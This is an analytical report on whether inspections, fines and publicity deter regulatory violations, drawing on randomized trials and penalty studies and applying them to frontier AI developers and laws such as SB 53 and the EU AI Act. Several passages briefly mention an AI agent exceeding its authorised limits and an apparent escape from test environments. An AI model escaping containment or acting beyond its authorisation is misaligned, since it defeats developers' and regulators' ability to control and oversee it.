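Neither trial tests inspection without penalties. In the federal programme, inspectors arrived unannounced, walked through the workplace, and usually ended by discussing any violations with managers, along with the strengths and weaknesses of their safety system. If there were violations, OSHA sent a citation a few weeks later, typically with a fine, which it often reduced if the employer corrected the fault immediately. Because workplaces were selected at random, the trial shows that this combination of advice, citations, fines and discounts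 for prompt repair prevents injuries, but not how much each part contributes. Cal/OSHA can also issue fines, and the California estimate is an average over all inspected workplaces, whether or not they were fined.

### Warnings in place of fines in Norway

A Norwegian experiment addresses the question more directly, because officials usually responded to violations with a warning. In 2007 the country's environment agency began to enforce rules on hazardous substances in imported goods such as electronics and toys, which it had hardly policed before. About 2,000 firms imported such goods from Asia, far more than the agency could check, so it randomly selected firms within groups based on size, type and likely harm. In *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, Telle (2012), who helped design the experiment, analysed 534 audits from the first three years.

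In Telle's study, some firms received a letter saying that audits would become more frequent. The letter also listed their main legal duties and reminded them that the agency could report serious violations to the police. When auditors checked firms a few months later, they found violations at 41 percent of those that had received the letter and 33 percent of those that had not. This difference is the opposite of what deterrence would predict, but it could easily have been due to chance. Telle admits that some firms may not have read or believed the letter.

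Being audited had a much larger effect. Auditors found violations at 26 percent of firms that had been audited the year before, compared with 41 percent of other firms. A visit by an official lowered the later violation rate by 28 percentage points, and even a self-audit, in which the firm filled in the agency's form and posted it back, lowered it by 12 points.

When the agency found a violation, it normally sent a letter that described the fault, set a deadline and asked for proof of correction. Only firms that failed to respond adequately faced anything harsher. This appears to fit Ayres and Braithwaite's prediction that most firms will correct violations in response to persuasion, the lowest level of the enforcement pyramid.

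Telle, however, thinks that detection alone could not have produced such an improvement, and that firms probably needed at least the threat of a sanction. In his view, the policy of second chances explains why audits worked and the letter did not. A firm that expects a warning first has good reason to comply only after it is caught, so the policy corrects only the violations that auditors find. His explanation fits the data, but so does the simpler one that audits taught importers rules they had never learned. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two because every firm faced the same policy on warnings and the same possible sanctions.

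The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The agency recorded whether a firm had broken a rule, but not how badly. Most of the audits were self-audits, which missed many violations. On-site audits found violations at 54 percent of firms and self-audits at only 30 percent, even though firms were randomly assigned to one type or the other. A firm filling in the self-audit form for a second time may also have learned which answers to avoid. Telle found a similar improvement after controlling for the type of the later audit, which reduces this concern but does not rule it out.

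Norwegian firms seem to comply more where the threat of punishment is credible. Nyborg and Telle (2004) found that the authorities enforced the rules laxly for minor violations, which were common. Serious violations, which carried a credible threat of harsh punishment, were less common. They offered this as a solution to Harrington's puzzle of why firms comply despite weak enforcement, and doubted that the puzzle was well documented anywhere. Serious violations may also be rarer for other reasons, such as being harder to hide.

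### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has strict limits on industrial pollution and a regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, that can close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment run with the board at 960 highly polluting plants from 2009 to 2011. The experiment assigned about half of the plants to extra inspections. New teams, each with a rehired retired scientist and a serving engineer, received a random list of these plants every morning. The board's officials handled the teams' reports like any others. The limits and the penalties did not change.

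Inspections rose from 1.4 a year at ordinary plants to 3.2 at the selected ones. The results became weaker at each later step:

- **Violations.** Citations for breaking a pollution limit more than doubled.
- **Threats.** Formal warnings of closure also rose.
- **Penalties.** Actual closures, disconnections and orders to install equipment rose by amounts too small to distinguish from chance.
- **Investment.** The selected plants installed no more pollution-control equipment than the others.

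At the end of the study, independent teams, mostly from university engineering departments, measured pollution at the plants, so the results don't rely on self-reported data. The board promised not to use the measurements for enforcement. At the ordinary plants, 61 percent of readings were within the limits. The share was 3.6 percentage points higher at the plants selected for extra inspections. If the extra inspections had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 9 percent of the time. Average pollution did not fall significantly. The improvement came mostly from plants that moved from slightly over a limit to slightly under it.

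In the published version, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) attribute the small effect of the many extra inspections to poor targeting. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it thought dirtiest. It inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but might inspect the worst ten times. The extra inspections were spread at random across plants and found fewer extreme polluters. In the study's model, an inspection the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. Johnson and colleagues similarly think OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

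In the summary published with their data, Duflo and colleagues reject a lack of sanctions as the explanation for the result, since the board often penalised extreme violators and followed up both kinds of inspection in the same way. The board did often penalise extreme violators, but the working paper shows that it kept its harshest penalties mainly for plants that exceeded a limit at least fivefold. In the first year, the extra inspections found roughly twice as many plants over the limit, but the number that far over was 35 in the selected group and 33 in the other. Almost all the additional violators were therefore plants that the board was unlikely to punish.

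The experiment raised ordinary violators' chance of detection, but their chance of punishment stayed close to zero. Their expected penalty therefore barely rose, and Becker's model would predict the very small change that the surveyors found. This explanation is compatible with the one based on targeting, which matters so much partly because only extreme polluters had much to fear. But if targeting is the problem, the board should send its inspectors to the dirtiest plants, whereas if ordinary violators feel safe, it should start punishing them. The experiment could not show which remedy would work better because it never varied the penalties.

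Duflo and colleagues estimated from the board's files that a typical plant in a long-running case had about a 4 percent chance of installing equipment at its next opportunity, or about 14 percent if it had recently been punished. The board did not choose at random whom to punish, and a closed plant often has to install equipment before it can reopen, so these estimates are weaker evidence for the penalty view than the experiment would have provided.

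Near the end of the experiment, the board sent randomly chosen plants a letter reminding them of their obligations. The letter had no detectable effect on pollution or compliance. Teaching by letter had also failed in Norway. An inspector may still teach more than a letter can by pointing out a faulty filter on site.

The Gujarat plants were also part of a separate experiment on outside auditors. State rules required 473 of them to hire a private auditor, and the plants' influence over the auditors had made the reports inaccurate. When the researchers made auditors more accountable to the regulator and less dependent on the plants, the auditors reported more truthfully. Pollution fell by nearly twice the estimated reduction from extra inspections, though that estimate is uncertain. All of the drop came from highly polluting plants, which were the ones the board punished, so accurate reports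 seem to have reduced pollution where plants faced a penalty. Plants that received both the audit reform and the extra inspections did no better than plants that received only one.

### Continuous monitoring, with and without a price

A later experiment in Gujarat came closer to separating monitoring from its consequences. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande, Ryan and Sudarshan, 2025) studied 317 industrial plants in Surat. Plants in both the treatment and control groups had devices in their chimneys that continuously measured particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, and sent the readings to the regulator.

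A lottery put about half of the plants into a market, where each had to hold permits for the particulates it emitted and could trade permits with other plants. A plant without enough permits lost money from a deposit it had paid in advance. The remaining plants stayed under the old limits, still backed by the threat of closure that ordinary violators had little reason to fear.

The plants in the emissions market emitted 20 to 30 percent less than the others, and they obtained almost all the permits they needed. Better detection cannot explain the difference, because the regulator could see the emissions of both groups. Unlike the others, the market plants had to pay for every extra kilogram they emitted. The penalty they faced was much milder than closure, but it was nearly certain.

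But the market changed more than the certainty of payment. It let plants that could clean up cheaply earn money by selling permits, so some of the reduction may have come from that reward. It also capped the group's total emissions. And because every plant in this comparison had monitors, the trial does not show that monitors alone had no effect.

### How far the evidence favours each view

| Evidence | What differed | Could a penalty follow? | Result | Which view it favours |
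|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper mills, orders (Shimshack and Ward) | Formal action without a fine | Yes, later | No detected effect | Penalties |
| Paper mills, inspections (Shimshack and Ward) | One extra inspection | Yes | Modest effect that faded within two years | Either |
| Pennsylvania factories (Haviland and colleagues) | Inspections with and without a penalty | Yes | Fewer injuries only after a penalty | Penalties, but the groups probably differed |
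| California workplaces (Levine and colleagues) | Random inspection | Yes | 9.4% fewer injuries | Either |
| Federal OSHA (Johnson and colleagues) | Random inspection | Yes, typically a fine | 9% fewer serious injuries | Either |
| Norway, letter (Telle) | Notice of more audits | Yes, usually after a warning | No improvement | Penalties, weakly |
| Norway, audits (Telle) | Audit the year before | Yes, usually after a warning | Violations at 26% of firms instead of 41% | Teaching, or the threat behind the warning |
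| Gujarat, inspections (Duflo and colleagues) | More than twice as many inspections | Yes, mainly for extreme polluters | Compliance up 3.6 points | Penalties, or poor targeting |
| Surat market (Greenstone and colleagues) | A price on emissions, with monitors in both groups | Yes, nearly certain in the market | 20–30% lower emissions | Penalties, or the chance to profit |

The evidence favours the penalty view, mainly because of two experiments in Gujarat. One sharply increased detection of ordinary violators but hardly changed their conduct. The other imposed a near-certain cost on plants that the regulator could already observe, and their conduct improved greatly. The paper mill study supports the same conclusion, although it was not randomised.

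The Norwegian audits are the best evidence that inspections can change behaviour by teaching firms the rules. The importers had dealt with almost no enforcement before 2007, so many of them may not have known what the law required. The Gujarat plants had dealt with the pollution board for years and learned nothing new from being reminded of the rules. Inspection without a penalty may therefore work better on firms that are new to a rule than on firms that know it and have decided that compliance costs too much.

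These studies provide little evidence about buyers, insurers and investors, because none of them released findings to some customers and withheld them from others. Shimshack and Ward included the income, house prices, unemployment and urban share of each mill's county, which might reflect pressure from neighbours. Most of these made no difference after they controlled for official enforcement, but mills in counties with higher unemployment violated less often, which Shimshack and Ward could not explain.

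In all of these studies, the authorities could in principle punish the firm. None shows what happens after an audit when nobody has the legal power to act on the finding, as will be the case for many recommendations in Illinois. Firms that ignored inspectors who could have punished them would probably also ignore auditors with no such power behind them. The Norwegian importers' improvement is weaker evidence that audits without that power would work, because the importers may have improved only because they knew a warning could lead to something worse.

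### A trial that would settle the matter

The cleanest test would randomly assign firms to two groups after an inspector had found a violation at each. Both groups would receive an explanation and advice, but one would also be fined, while the other would receive a binding promise that it would not be punished for that violation. Since every firm in the comparison would have been found in violation, the test would avoid the main weakness of the OSHA research. A third group of firms, with no inspection, would show whether the penalty-free visits achieved anything.

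The trial would need independent measurements that the regulator could not use, as in Gujarat, or the promise would mean little. Surveyors should record the cost of each correction and return for at least two or three years, because the effect of inspections at the paper mills faded quickly. If firms facing no fine fixed only the cheap faults, Becker's model of a calculating firm would explain that well enough, but it would not explain their paying for expensive repairs too.

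Such a trial would have to be large. If about 60 percent of firms would comply anyway, detecting a 10-percentage-point improvement takes roughly 380 firms per group by the usual statistical standards, and detecting a 5-point improvement takes about 1,500. Regulators would also have to exclude hazards that could kill someone during the trial, so the results would apply mainly to less serious violations.

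There are too few frontier AI developers for a trial of this kind. An audit of one developer could produce dozens of findings, and a regulator could in theory choose at random which minor ones to back with a penalty. But the same managers would handle all the findings, so a penalty for one would probably change how they treated the others.

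## Does a penalty on one firm change what other firms do?

If a fine on one firm also changes what other firms do, a study of only the fined firm will badly understate the fine's effect. Much of the evidence comes from American factories that discharge into rivers. These factories seem to respond to a neighbour's fine almost as strongly as to their own.

### Separating the fined mill from its neighbours

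In their 2005 study of 217 paper mills, Shimshack and Ward recorded, for each mill in each month, whether its regulator had fined any mill in the past year and whether it had fined that mill. They counted a drop in violations after a fine on any mill as a general effect, shared by every mill under the regulator, and any further drop at the fined mill as an effect specific to that mill.

Suppose a state fines mill A, and violations then become half as likely at A and at its neighbours B and C. The general effect would explain the whole improvement. If violations instead fell by half at B and C but by three quarters at A, the extra fall at A would be specific to the fined mill.

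Nearly all of the improvement came from the general effect of fines on mills in the state. For each fine, Shimshack and Ward used their model to predict the state's violation rate with and without it. On average, the general effect cut the probability of a violation by about 64 percent in the year after the fine, with a range from 31 to 75 percent across states. Including the extra effect on the fined mill raised the average reduction only to 67 percent, and that extra effect could have been zero. In the second year, the general effect shrank to about 27 percent, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

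The mills recorded only about two violations a year for each regulator, so a cut of two thirds would typically prevent one or two. The result also rests on just 24 fines.

Recovery from a bad spell probably does not explain the year-long fall, because bad spells in these data faded within about three months, before the average fine arrived.

### Whether a fine exists and how large it is

The fines ranged from $500 to $600,000. When Shimshack and Ward measured the size of the fine instead of whether the regulator had imposed one, they found that a 1 percent larger fine cut the probability of a violation in the state by only 0.11 percent. At that rate, doubling a fine would cut violations by about 7 percent, whereas imposing any fine cut them by more than 60 percent. Mills seem to learn mainly that their regulator is willing to impose fines. If so, a regulator with few legal staff would do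 better to impose several modest fines over several years than to put all its staff on one large case.

The comparison depends partly on the formula. Shimshack and Ward used the logarithm of the fine, which assumes that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Their formula therefore could not show, for example, that fines have little effect until they are large.

Shimshack's 2007 review describes a study by Sarah Stafford of 8,411 American facilities that produced hazardous waste. A rule change raised their potential fines by a factor of 10 to 20, but the probability of a violation fell by only about 15 percent. The review also covers a survey of 233 firms by Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan. Of the managers who replied, 89 percent could recall a penalty on another firm, but they often remembered the violation and not the size of the penalty.

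In the same survey, 63 percent said they had taken some environmental action after learning of a penalty elsewhere. In follow-up interviews, few managers described a specific step to avoid the same violation. More often, they said the news had reminded them to pay attention, which fits both the teaching view and the penalty view. Managers who already take the rules seriously may also follow enforcement news more closely, so the answers do not prove that the news changed their conduct.

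### Mills that were already within their limits

Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, found that even mills discharging a third of what their permits allowed cut their discharges after their state fined another mill. In the simplest version of Becker's model, such mills have no reason to care about a neighbour's fine. Thirteen of the 28 states in the sample imposed fines, 39 in all, with a median of $9,000. In the year after a state fined one mill, discharges of the two main pollutants at other mills in the state fell by about 7 percent.

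After a fine, mills' discharges fell in every part of the range examined, including the cleanest quarter. They fell more at the dirtier end, as one would expect of mills closer to a violation. Most of the total reduction came from discharges that were already legal.

Shimshack and Ward's explanation is that mills cannot fully control what they discharge. Treatment plants use microorganisms to break down waste, and their performance varies with temperature, acidity and the mix of incoming waste. About half of the violations for biochemical oxygen demand came from mills whose typical discharge was less than half the limit. When a neighbouring mill is fined, a mill expects its own violations to cost more, so it leaves a wider margin below the limit.

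The data support this for biochemical oxygen demand. After another mill was fined, mills with a greater risk of an accidental violation cut that pollutant more. Suspended solids, the other pollutant, instead fell most at mills that risked violating the limit for biochemical oxygen demand, probably because the same equipment removes both. Studies that count only violations miss these reductions.

### Publicity without a larger fine

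A firm can respond to another firm's penalty only if it hears about it. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used an OSHA press release policy to separate the effect of publicity from that of the fine. From 2009, OSHA's regional offices sent a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff had similar records and paid similar amounts, but only those above it got the publicity. OSHA did not announce the cutoffs, so employers could not aim to stay just under them.

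*Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of Johnson's paper, reports that violations were 73 percent lower at similar workplaces within about three miles of one that OSHA had publicised in a press release. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match one press release. He had put the number at 40 or more in an earlier draft (2017), so the estimate of equivalent inspections is much less certain than the fall in violations. In that draft, he also found fewer serious accidents nearby, which makes it less likely that employers had merely learned to hide hazards from inspectors.

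The improvement appeared only where unions were strong. Johnson concludes that employers feared their workers' response, because workers with bargaining power could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. This is some of the best evidence that a non-legal consequence can change firms' conduct. But every press release announced a substantial government fine, so the study does not show what publicity would achieve without one.

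News of enforcement can also spread between households. In Austria, inspectors check whether people with a television have paid the licence fee. *Enforcement Spillovers* (Rincke and Traxler, 2011) used snowfall to isolate the effect of these checks, because snow affects how many households inspectors can visit but should not otherwise change willingness to pay. On average, three detections led one additional household to comply, and compliance rose even among people no inspector had visited.

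A case against one firm may also help the authorities catch others. *Spillover Effect of Antitrust Enforcement* (1986) applies this idea to cartels in American highway construction, where an initial indictment could reveal evidence of other offences in the industry. Competitors then have reason to worry even if they think the regulator is no tougher than before, because they are more likely to be caught.

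### Where the effect stops or reverses

A regulator's reputation fades, and its effect seems to stop at the border of the regulator's authority. In a study by Wayne Gray and Ronald Shadbegian that Shimshack reviews, air pollution inspections improved compliance at nearby plants in the same state but not across the state line. Shimshack also describes a 1989 study by Jonathan Feinstein that found no specific or general deterrence from safety sanctions at 17 nuclear power generators. Each plant already had a resident inspector and averaged more than one additional evaluation a month, so managers may have learned little from another sanction.

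Another weakness is that mills report their own data, so they might respond to a neighbour's fine by under-reporting. Shimshack and Ward checked for this by comparing reports from months with and without an inspector present, assuming that mills report honestly in front of an inspector. They found no significant difference, even in the year after a fine. This comparison would miss a mill that cleaned up for each inspection and under-reported afterwards, though its staff would risk prison for false reports.

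Penalties can also increase pollution elsewhere. Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack (2017), in *Enforcement Spillovers*, studied large plants in the paper, chemical, petroleum and steel industries from 1998 to 2006. Their sample had 144 fines, with a median of $11,500. They estimated what happened to suspended solids at other plants in the year after each fine:

| Other plants | Change in discharges |
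|---|---|
| Same state, same industry | 9–13% lower |
| Same state, different industry | 2–4% lower |
| Different state, same industry, within 600 miles | 3–4% higher |

The increase probably came through the product market. If a fine leads mills in Georgia to cut pollution by producing less, customers may buy more from mills in Alabama, which have no reason to fear Georgia's regulator and so produce and pollute more. By a rough calculation, these increases could cancel as much as 70 percent of the reduction in the state that issued the fine.

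Evans and colleagues had no data on how much each plant produced, so they could not observe production moving between states. The increase across state lines was also statistically weaker than the reductions within a state. But the increase was larger at firms with a single plant, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that companies were moving work between their own plants.

Enforcement can also shift resources. A regulator whose lawyers are busy with one firm has less time for the others, and firms that realise this may relax. A company that moves its few compliance staff to the plant in trouble may leave its other plants short-staffed. The general effect of a penalty is therefore an average of several responses, some of them harmful.

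### What a first penalty might do to frontier AI developers

The first penalties should have an unusually strong effect on other firms, because the few frontier developers watch each other closely and have seen almost no penalties so far. In a survey by Oregon's environment agency, small companies responded less to enforcement against other firms, partly because they had not heard about it, whereas every frontier developer would hear about a penalty on a rival.

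Developers also resemble the clean mills, because they cannot fully control what they release. A company may intend to keep every AI agent within its authorised limits and still have one exceed them. If it sees a rival penalised for such an accident, it has reason to take more precautions, for example by giving agents less internet access during tests.

Having several regulators may strengthen or weaken a penalty's effect on other firms. A paper mill answers mainly to one state, whereas a large AI developer may answer to California, Illinois, New York and the European Commission at once. A fine from the Commission would be weak evidence of whether California's Attorney General will sue. But developers often sell the same model in many places, so a safeguard they build to satisfy the Commission may also protect Californians. That benefit would be smaller if developers responded by keeping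 some products out of Europe.

A developer covered by California's SB 53 writes its own framework and can change it, whereas a paper mill cannot rewrite its permit. If California penalised a company for failing to run a test that its framework promised, rivals could run their own tests more carefully, or they could remove similar promises from their frameworks. Removing the promises would also reduce violations, but it would make nobody safer. Developers have less room to do this when the penalty is for breaking a rule that the state or the Commission sets, for example by refusing access for an evaluation.

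The fading of a fine's effect is a bigger problem when there are few firms. A regulator watching half a dozen developers might not find a punishable violation every year, especially if its last fine worked. If the mills' figures applied to developers and a fine had no effect after its second year, annual fines would keep violations about 64 percent lower, but one fine every four years would lower them by only about 23 percent on average.

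Competition could also reverse the effect. If a penalty made one developer delay a model, customers might move to a rival outside the regulator's reach, which would then have more money to develop its own models. Evans and colleagues simulated an industry of ten firms in which tougher enforcement against one firm did not change the regulator's reputation. The other nine increased their pollution by almost as much as the targeted firm cut its own. The risk is smaller where the main rivals all answer to the same authority, because a penalty on one would then worry the others too.

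California's suit against OpenAI is so far a poor test of whether penalties change what other firms do. No court has imposed a penalty, and developers had about four months to react to the Hugging Face attack before the state sued. If a rival tightened its test environments in September, fear of another escape would explain it as well as fear of the Attorney General.

A better test would compare different faults at the same companies. If the Commission fined one provider for ignoring a request to restrict a model, outside evaluators could check whether other providers began to act faster on its requests while handling faults that no authority had punished as before. If the fine deterred other providers, the effect should appear within months and weaken after a year or so without another fine. Providers that do not sell in Europe would be a rough comparison group.

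The evaluators would need to see the companies' systems directly, since a drop in reported incidents after the fine could mean that developers had become either safer or more secretive. If developers' frameworks also grew vaguer, and evaluators kept finding as many faults as before, the fine would have led developers to avoid liability without reducing the danger.

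## Can fines deter very large firms?

Fines with a median of $9,000 were enough to make American paper mills pollute less. OpenAI takes in that much about every four seconds, if press reports of its revenue are right. In Becker's model, a firm's size doesn't matter in itself, because the firm compares the expected penalty with what it gains from the violation. A $1 million fine that is certain to be imposed will deter even a huge company from a violation that saves it $100,000. But a large firm's decisions apply to more customers, so it usually gains more from skipping a safeguard. American laws on frontier AI set the same maximum fine for every large developer.

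### When a fine becomes a price

To deter a violation, a fine must exceed the firm's gain divided by the chance of punishment. The chemical company that could save $10 million by leaving out its treatment system had a 5 percent chance of being punished, so only a fine above $200 million would deter it. If the fine is smaller, the firm can treat it as an expense, paying it occasionally and continuing the violation.

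Economists don't always object to firms treating a fine as a price. Polinsky and Shavell's fine, which equals the harm divided by the chance that the firm has to pay, is designed to let a firm go ahead whenever its gain is larger than the harm. That makes sense for a spill that someone can clean up, but much less sense for a harm that nobody can value or compensate.

A small fine can encourage the conduct it is meant to stop. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, observed 10 private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child they collected 10 minutes late or more, while the other four charged nothing. The six dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The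 table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Parents were late twice as often under the fine, and lateness stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not choose between them. Parents may have feared an unspecified consequence of being late too often, such as the centre expelling their child, and learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. Or they may have begun to see the teacher's extra time as a service they could buy rather than a kindness.

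The fine was tiny. Babysitters in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and the centres charged 1,400 a month. Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. The result may also not generalise well. In an online survey reported in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2019), people given the same scenario expected to be late less often if there was a fine. Such predictions are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, but the original study covered only 10 centres in one part of one city.

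The first explanation carries over to companies more easily than the second. A developer that has never seen a regulator act may worry about lawsuits, court orders and bans. If its first bad audit leads only to a $1 million fine, it learns that the worst outcome is a fine it can easily afford. The paper mills reacted in the opposite way, probably because many had expected no penalty at all. A first fine can therefore frighten or reassure an industry, depending on what firms expected before it. Earnhart and Friesen found that, among chemical plants, the chance of a penalty had a larger effect than its size, both where enforcement was weak and penalties backfired, and where enforcement was strong and penalties worked.

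### When the harm is larger than the firm

A fine, like a damages award, can also fail to deter because the firm cannot pay it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that this distorts both a firm's decision to take on a risky activity and its spending on safety. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that it should not, because it could never pay for the billions of dollars of damage that an accident might cause, and then spend too little on making the plant safe.

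Raising the fine cannot solve this, but changing what triggers the fine can help. The developer in the earlier example owns $5 billion and has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster. A safeguard costing $4 million a year would halve that risk, preventing $25 million of expected damage a year.

- **Strict liability.** The developer pays for any disaster it causes, however careful it was. The safeguard cuts its own expected loss from $5 million to $2.5 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it does without.
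- **Negligence.** The developer pays only if it left out the safeguard. Installing the safeguard removes the whole $5 million expected loss, so it is worth buying.

Shavell concluded that this limit on assets is less of a problem under a negligence rule for this reason. Audits could make such a rule easier to apply to AI, because a report that recommended the safeguard would help a court decide whether the developer had been careless. The rule still fails if the safeguard costs more than $5 million a year, even though the safeguard would be worth having at any cost up to $25 million.

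Besides making insurance compulsory, the government can require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that both policies can improve firms' decisions but can also keep out firms with few assets whose activities would be worthwhile. Insurers also find some precautions easier to check than others. In the nuclear example, an insurer can check whether the company has installed a safety device but may struggle to judge how well the company trains its operators. An AI insurer would probably have the same difficulty judging whether a developer's staff take alarms seriously.

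### The record of very large fines

The largest test of a fine on a technology company came in July 2019, when the FTC (2019), the US consumer protection agency, announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 order. The fine was almost 20 times the largest earlier privacy penalty anywhere. Facebook had agreed to the order, which barred it from misleading users about privacy and required it to hire an independent assessor every two years. The agency alleged that Facebook had shared people's data with app developers through their friends' accounts, even when those people had chosen stricter settings. The fine was about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion, or roughly 33 days of sales.

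Investors did not seem alarmed by the fine. Facebook's shares closed up 1.8 percent when newspapers reported the settlement, according to Firstpost's *Facebook ordered $5 billion settlement by US regulators over privacy issues*. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook is actually richer* put the rise in the company's market value at about $10 billion, twice the fine, and attributed the rise to a settlement that did not change how Facebook made money. This is weak evidence that the fine cost Facebook nothing. The company had already set aside $3 billion, so investors expected a large penalty and may have been relieved that it was not larger. The FTC had at first considered tens of billions, according to a Washington Post report cited in Fox Business' *Facebook investors shrug off $5B fine, as critics blast FTC* (2019). The shares also opened lower the following Monday, according to Axios' *Facebook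 shareholders breathe sigh of relief on $5 billion FTC fine* (2019).

Rohit Chopra, one of the two commissioners who voted against the deal, made a better argument in his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019). He objected that his colleagues had cited no estimate of what Facebook gained from the violations, so nobody could tell whether $5 billion exceeded the gain. He thought it did not. In a 2012 case against Google, the agency had obtained more than five times the company's unjust gains. Chopra also pointed out that PricewaterhouseCoopers, the assessor, had been evaluating Facebook's privacy policies while the violations took place.

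The 2019 settlement tried to fix the assessor's role by requiring it to gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers say, and by letting the FTC approve or remove the assessor. But Chopra complained that the order gave the assessor no standard for judging whether the privacy programme worked. He compared this to letting carmakers list the pros and cons of seatbelts and then decide whether to install them.

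In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaching the new order as well, and sought further restrictions, including a ban on selling information about minors for targeted advertising. Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025) reports that an appeals court allowed Meta's challenge to the agency's action to proceed. The two sides were still in court in April 2026, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). The 2023 accusation remains unproven, but the $5 billion fine did not end the dispute over Facebook's conduct.

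The European Union has fined the same few companies repeatedly. In 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, the EU fined Google €460 million under the Digital Markets Act, again for favouring its own services, and a further €430 million for restrictions on app developers. Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches* also lists fines on Google of €4.125 billion over Android and, in 2025, €2.95 billion over advertising technology, as well as Digital Markets Act fines of €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta. European data-protection fines are of a similar size. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, both for sending Europeans' data abroad.

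These sums are small for the companies concerned. Alphabet, Google's parent, took in about $400 billion in 2025, so the July 2026 fines of about $1 billion were less than a day of revenue.

Google has nevertheless changed some of its conduct. It had started testing and rolling out changes before the July decision, according to Ziady (2026), *Europe fines Google $1 billion for ‘harming’ rivals*. The changes were probably not just cosmetic, since Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, complained that the company was having to remove search features that users love, such as instant hotel prices. *EU Fines Google Under Digital Markets Act* (RTTNews, 2026) reports that the Commission saw meaningful progress and thought further fines less likely if it continued. But the changes Google made before the fine were a response to a two-year investigation and the prospect of penalties, not to the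 fine itself. The decision gave Google 60 days to comply or face further penalties.

Repeat offending is common among large companies more generally. Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said in 2021 that between 10 and 20 percent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. That figure doesn't prove that fines fail, because companies with more employees have more chances to break the law, and nobody knows how often these companies would have offended without the earlier penalties.

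### Eight minutes of revenue

Press reports in September 2026 put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. The figure is unaudited and comes from unnamed sources, and it projects recent sales over a full year rather than counting revenue earned in the past twelve months. At that rate, OpenAI would take in about $8 million an hour, or $192 million a day.

The $1 million maximum for one violation of California's SB 53 would equal less than eight minutes of revenue. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. The higher fine is about 1.6 percent of daily revenue. The European maximum of 3 percent of annual turnover would be $2.1 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. It would probably be lower for a company growing this fast, because the AI Act uses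 turnover in the previous financial year. If that turnover had been $35 billion, the maximum would be $1.05 billion.

Revenue is only a rough guide, since what matters is the gain from the violation. Suppose a developer could release a new model four weeks early by leaving out a safeguard that the law requires. The value of doing so depends on several assumptions:

- The developer takes in $70 billion a year.
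- The new model raises its revenue by 10 percent from the day of release.
- Half of the extra revenue is left after the cost of serving customers.
- The early release wins no customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival for good.

The extra revenue over four weeks would be about $537 million, and the gain about $270 million. The table compares that gain with each penalty.

| Penalty | Amount | Time needed to earn it | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
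|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Under 8 minutes | Even certainty is not enough |
| RAISE Act 2.0, repeat violation lasting 28 days | $84 million | About 10.5 hours | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU AI Act, 3% of $70 billion | $2.1 billion | About 11 days | About 13% |

The 10 percent figure is a guess, and the answer depends on it. If the model raised revenue by only 1 percent, the gain would be $27 million, and the daily fine would deter the early release if the chance of punishment were above about a third. The $1 million fine would still be too small, because it would deter the release only if the new model added less than about $26 million a year to revenue, which is under 0.04 percent of the total.

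Some of the assumptions understate the gain, since an early release might win customers who stay for years or help to raise money from investors. Others could overstate it, for example if the developer could add the safeguard while it finished testing the model. A court might also count many violations instead of one. The company would also pay lawyers and perhaps lose customers, which could easily cost more than the fine.

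A fine is often the smallest part of what a penalty costs a firm. In fiscal year 2011, EPA enforcement required companies to pay $168 million in fines and invest about $19 billion in pollution control, according to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*. A firm that would readily pay a fine may be much less willing to pay for the required changes.

### Daily fines and forfeited profits

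A daily fine deters delay only if it exceeds what the firm gains each day. In the example above, the developer makes about $9.6 million a day from the early release, so a fine of $3 million a day would still leave it $6.6 million a day better off. The Digital Markets Act ties daily penalties to company size, allowing up to 5 percent of average daily worldwide turnover. For a developer with annual turnover of $70 billion, the maximum would be about $9.6 million a day, which happens to match the gain.

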